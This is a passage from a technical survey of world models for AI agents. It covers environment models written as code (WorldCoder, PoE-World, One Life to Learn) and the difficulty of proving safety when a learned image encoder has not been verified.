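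A proof about the fitted formula applies to an agent that plans with the formula, given an error bound measured on real transitions. If the agent keeps planning with the neural network, the formula only approximates the model the agent uses.

### Environment models written as programs

Many environments follow rules more than physical laws. For example, a door opens if the agent holds a key, a rule that is hard to describe with a sum of sines but takes only one line of code. WorldCoder, a 2024 system, has a language model write the environment's transition function in Python and correct the code when it contradicts the recorded data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning then takes little compute, because the agent runs the program without calling the language model again.

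*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planning with a generated program and planning with a language model in a small test environment. Looking three steps ahead in the program took 0.03 seconds, and the planner scored 7.5 points, the same as with the true rules. When a language model predicted each next state instead, looking only two steps ahead took 86 seconds and the agent scored zero, compared with 3.8 for random actions. Some of the language model's failures were replies that the planner could not parse, so the zero does not reflect only the quality of its predictions.

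Automatic repair works much like the model-based loop. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), which covers games with hidden information, the system runs the program on recorded data, lists up to 20 wrong predictions, and asks the language model for a local fix, for up to three rounds. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) applies the idea to physical tasks. As in LLM-SR, a language model leaves the constants blank for an optimiser to fill in. It writes six candidate programs, and the method keeps the one with the lowest rollout error on held-out data. This raised scores from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT and from 88.5% to 98.9% on Reacher. Programs from other code-writing methods moved a two-link arm's fingertip like a free point, although its position depends on the arm's joint angles.

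A single large program becomes hard to write as the environment grows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small programs instead. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives a certain velocity. Each program i assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible outcome, and the model combines them as

p(outcome) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

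Training fits the weights θ to the data and removes programs whose weights are too small. Unlike a single formula, such a model can represent two separate outcomes, such as the ball rolling left or right after it hits a peg. One program gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and the other two positions 0.1 each, and a second program gives "right" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With both weights equal to 1, the combined model predicts left and right with 47% probability each and the middle with 6%.

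Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari video games, giving their agent a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. Only their agent got the key, and PPO failed even after 20 million steps. In Pong, their agent lost by about 12 points, WorldCoder by 17, and PPO by 21 after 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO won by 17. The programs can total more than 4,000 lines, so a person can read any single rule but would need a long time to check them all.

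In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) make each rule apply only when its precondition holds and predict only what it changes. Their agent explores for a single episode in a survival game with randomly moving enemies. In tests with 7 to 11 candidates for the next state, the model ranked the true one first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of fitting the weights and 8.5% for random guessing. WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens at random, never ranked it first. The model was also used to compare two plans in each of three scenarios, and it preferred the better plan every time, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

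The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists formal verification and exact reproducibility among the advantages of programs, and the need for a new program in each environment as their main limitation. Verification is simplest when the program is deterministic and has few states, because a computer can then check every state and action. It is harder for PoE-World, which adds noise to each rule so that no outcome has a probability of exactly zero. A strict proof would therefore have to treat almost any outcome as possible unless the model has also learned a hard constraint that rules it out.

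### The unverified encoder

A proof about equations in a compressed space does not cover the encoder that maps images into that space. Write s for the real state, g(s) for the camera image and h for the encoder, so that the equations start from z = h(g(s)). A safety proof about the predicted values of z applies to the real machine only if two conditions hold:

1. After every real step, the encoding of the new image lies within ε of the equations' prediction.
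2. The encoding of every unsafe state lies in the region that the proof treats as unsafe.

The first condition is not enough, because an encoder could meet it by returning the same number for every image. The equation z′ = z would then have zero prediction error, and a verifier could easily prove that z never changes. But a fallen pole would have the same encoding as an upright one, so the proof would be no evidence of safety.

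Real encoders can fail less obviously. On the cart-pole, one version of world2vec had a rollout consistency of 89%, but a separate network could recover only 39% of the variance in the physical state from its encodings. If a safe and an unsafe state share the same encoding, they cannot be distinguished by any proof in the compressed space. Schmidt and colleagues state that the map from s to z must be invertible, so that z is only a change of coordinates. Their theory gives conditions under which training should find such a map, but it does not guarantee that a particular trained encoder is invertible.

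The second condition also requires converting between z and physical quantities. In Wolf and colleagues' fluid model, a limit on the speed at one point is easy to state in the 882 observed values, but in the six compressed numbers it depends on the decoder. A verifier would therefore have to bound the decoder network as well as the 29 terms.

Tools such as CROWN can bound an encoder's output over a set of images, but someone must first define a set that includes every shadow, reflection and camera position the robot might meet. An engineer can instead test the encoder statistically, for example by attaching an angle sensor to the pole's hinge and comparing its readings with the angle decoded from the images. This gives an average miss rate for images like those in the test, which may not hold under new lighting.

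Programs have the same weakness when their inputs come from images. PoE-World relies on an object detector that its developers had to adapt by hand for each game, so they tested only two. If the detector misses a skull, the model can't apply its rule about skulls. The concept-grounded models in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) are an extreme case, because people write all the rules by hand and training adjusts only the encoder.
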